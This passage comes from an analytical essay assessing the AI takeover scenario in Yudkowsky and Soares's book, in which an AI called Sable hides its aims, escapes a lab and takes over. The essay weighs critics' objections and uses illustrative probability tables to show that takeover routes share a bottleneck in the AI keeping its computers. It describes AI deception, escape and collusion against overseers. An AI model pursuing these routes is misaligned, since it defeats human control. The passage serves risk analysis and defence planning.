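Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that each obstacle Sable overcomes is also a chance to stop it. If Galvanic had paid attention when Sable began to think in a new language, Sable would have had more trouble hiding its aims. Better security could have prevented the theft of its weights, and cheap models could read another AI's memories and messages for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they grant that a later start would make the world somewhat safer, but only if people used the extra time for changes such as compulsory checks on DNA orders and a great effort on cybersecurity.

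Adler mentions another sceptic, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and do significant damage. Lee doubts that it could cause extinction, partly because he doubts that great intelligence makes so much difference. So someone can accept the story's early steps and still reject its ending.

Kraus also objects that the world around Sable hardly changes. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet there is no meaningful regulation, Galvanic does no real safety testing, and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. The complaint about testing is a little unfair, because Galvanic has half a dozen safeguards against escape and has tested them on earlier models. They fail because Sable's way of thinking has changed. Kraus's complaint about suspicion is stronger.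 Investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, and although those agents were much less careful than Sable, people investigating a strange disaster would now consider AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is slight evidence against them, though responding to a pandemic would be much harder.

Clara Collier worries about superintelligence herself, but *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a premise they barely defend. They assume that one AI system will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that no other system will be able to counter it. If AI improves more gradually, people can learn from weaker systems and will get more than one chance to make a dangerous one safe. Even *AI 2027*, a fairly extreme scenario, forecasts several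 competing AI systems becoming more power-seeking over years. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier was not persuaded.

The book's website gives a fuller answer in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* Yudkowsky and Soares call a sudden gap their best guess but say their argument doesn't require one. They point out that similar systems can have very different effects. In a nuclear chain reaction, 100 neutrons become about 13 after a hundred generations if each produces 0.98 new ones on average, and about 720 if each produces 1.02. They also note that AlphaGo and ChatGPT had no equals when they first appeared. But other companies soon caught up with ChatGPT, and neither program gave its owner any control over competitors.

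Yudkowsky and Soares think the later part of the story would be much the same with several AI systems, because the systems would cooperate and leave nothing for humans. Kraus replies that good enough alignment, even if imperfect, might prevent widespread collusion. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer has the same weakness as Karnofsky's, since AI systems with different goals also have reasons to fear each other. So Collier is right that the number of systems matters. A gradual takeoff makes Sable's unopposed rise much less likely, though it doesn't refute the argument.

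In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object more generally that the book offers parables and a long piece of fiction instead of a theory that data could disprove. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer. Their objection fits the book's ending, but many of the earlier steps are testable. Researchers can already measure how well models hack networks or hide their abilities, and poor performance would count against Sable's escape.

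### Combining several routes

Someone who doubts each step of the Sable story might conclude that the whole story is very unlikely. If takeover needs four steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of completing all four is about 41 per cent (0.8^4). But Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an AI would have many options, and additional routes raise the total chance of takeover. All the numbers in this part are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

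Suppose four routes to takeover each have a 10 per cent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 34 per cent. But the routes may all depend on the same condition, such as the AI having computers nobody can shut down. The table keeps each route at 10 per cent and varies how much the routes depend on that condition.

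| Chance that the condition holds | Chance that each route works if it does | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the extra routes don't raise the chance of success, because whenever one of them works, they all do. An advocate who lists ten ways for an AI to win therefore has to say what they have in common. Nearly all of Sable's routes require it to deceive Galvanic, keep its computers running and have people or robots do physical work.

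When all the routes depend on a condition like this, defenders can make every route less likely to succeed by making the condition less likely. In the row where the condition has a 20 per cent chance, completely blocking one of the four routes lowers the total only from 19 to 17.5 per cent. Halving the chance that the AI can keep its computers lowers every route from 10 to 5 per cent, and the total to about 9 per cent. Securing data centres might therefore achieve more than preparing for each kind of attack separately.

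The same row helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares are so much more confident than their critics. If a superintelligence were certain to always be able to protect its computers, and everything else stayed the same, the total would rise from 19 to 94 per cent. Someone who is sure of this will expect humans to lose, even if each plan has only a 50 per cent chance of working.

As with hacking, the total chance of success also falls if failed attempts can get the AI shut down for good. If each failure carries a 50 per cent chance of that, four independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a total of about 17 per cent instead of 34. An AI could wait until it was stronger, but that works only if nobody discovers it in the meantime.

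### Common errors

Comparing an AI with one person is the easiest mistake to make, because the numbers sound impressive. Examples include the phrase "better than any expert" and Sable's fourteen thousand years. AI Frontiers repeats the authors' example of a language model with an account on X, @Truth_Terminal, that holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its followers for money. This would be a fortune for a person, but the US armed forces spend about as much in half an hour. It is also a mistake to compare the roughly 20 years it takes to raise a human adult with the almost instant copying of an AI, because an employer who needs another worker hires someone who is already an adult.

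An argument freezes institutions at today's level when it assumes that AI will improve but that everyone else will have only the tools they have now. Readers can check for this by asking what year the scenario takes place and what tools the defenders would have by then. Kraus objects to the Sable story mostly on these grounds. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and freeze the AI, for instance by treating a laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 as evidence about what AI will do in 2030.

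Another mistake is to demand a single decisive capability when the argument claims a combination. A critic who makes this mistake dismisses hacking because defenders can unplug machines, persuasion because people can refuse, and money because governments can seize it. Each reply may be correct, but stolen money can pay for computers, and a persuaded official can delay the order to unplug them. Readers of the large table above could easily make this mistake, since eight of its nine rows have "No" under "Would it be enough?" A fair critic has to show that the capabilities would also fail together, or that they share a bottleneck.

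An argument treats a test score as power when it goes straight from a result to control of the world without naming anything the AI would then possess. A model that completes a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts has a useful skill, but it controls no computers outside the test. The OpenAI model that produced hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026 was ahead of whole fields on some problems, but OpenAI still decided who could use it.
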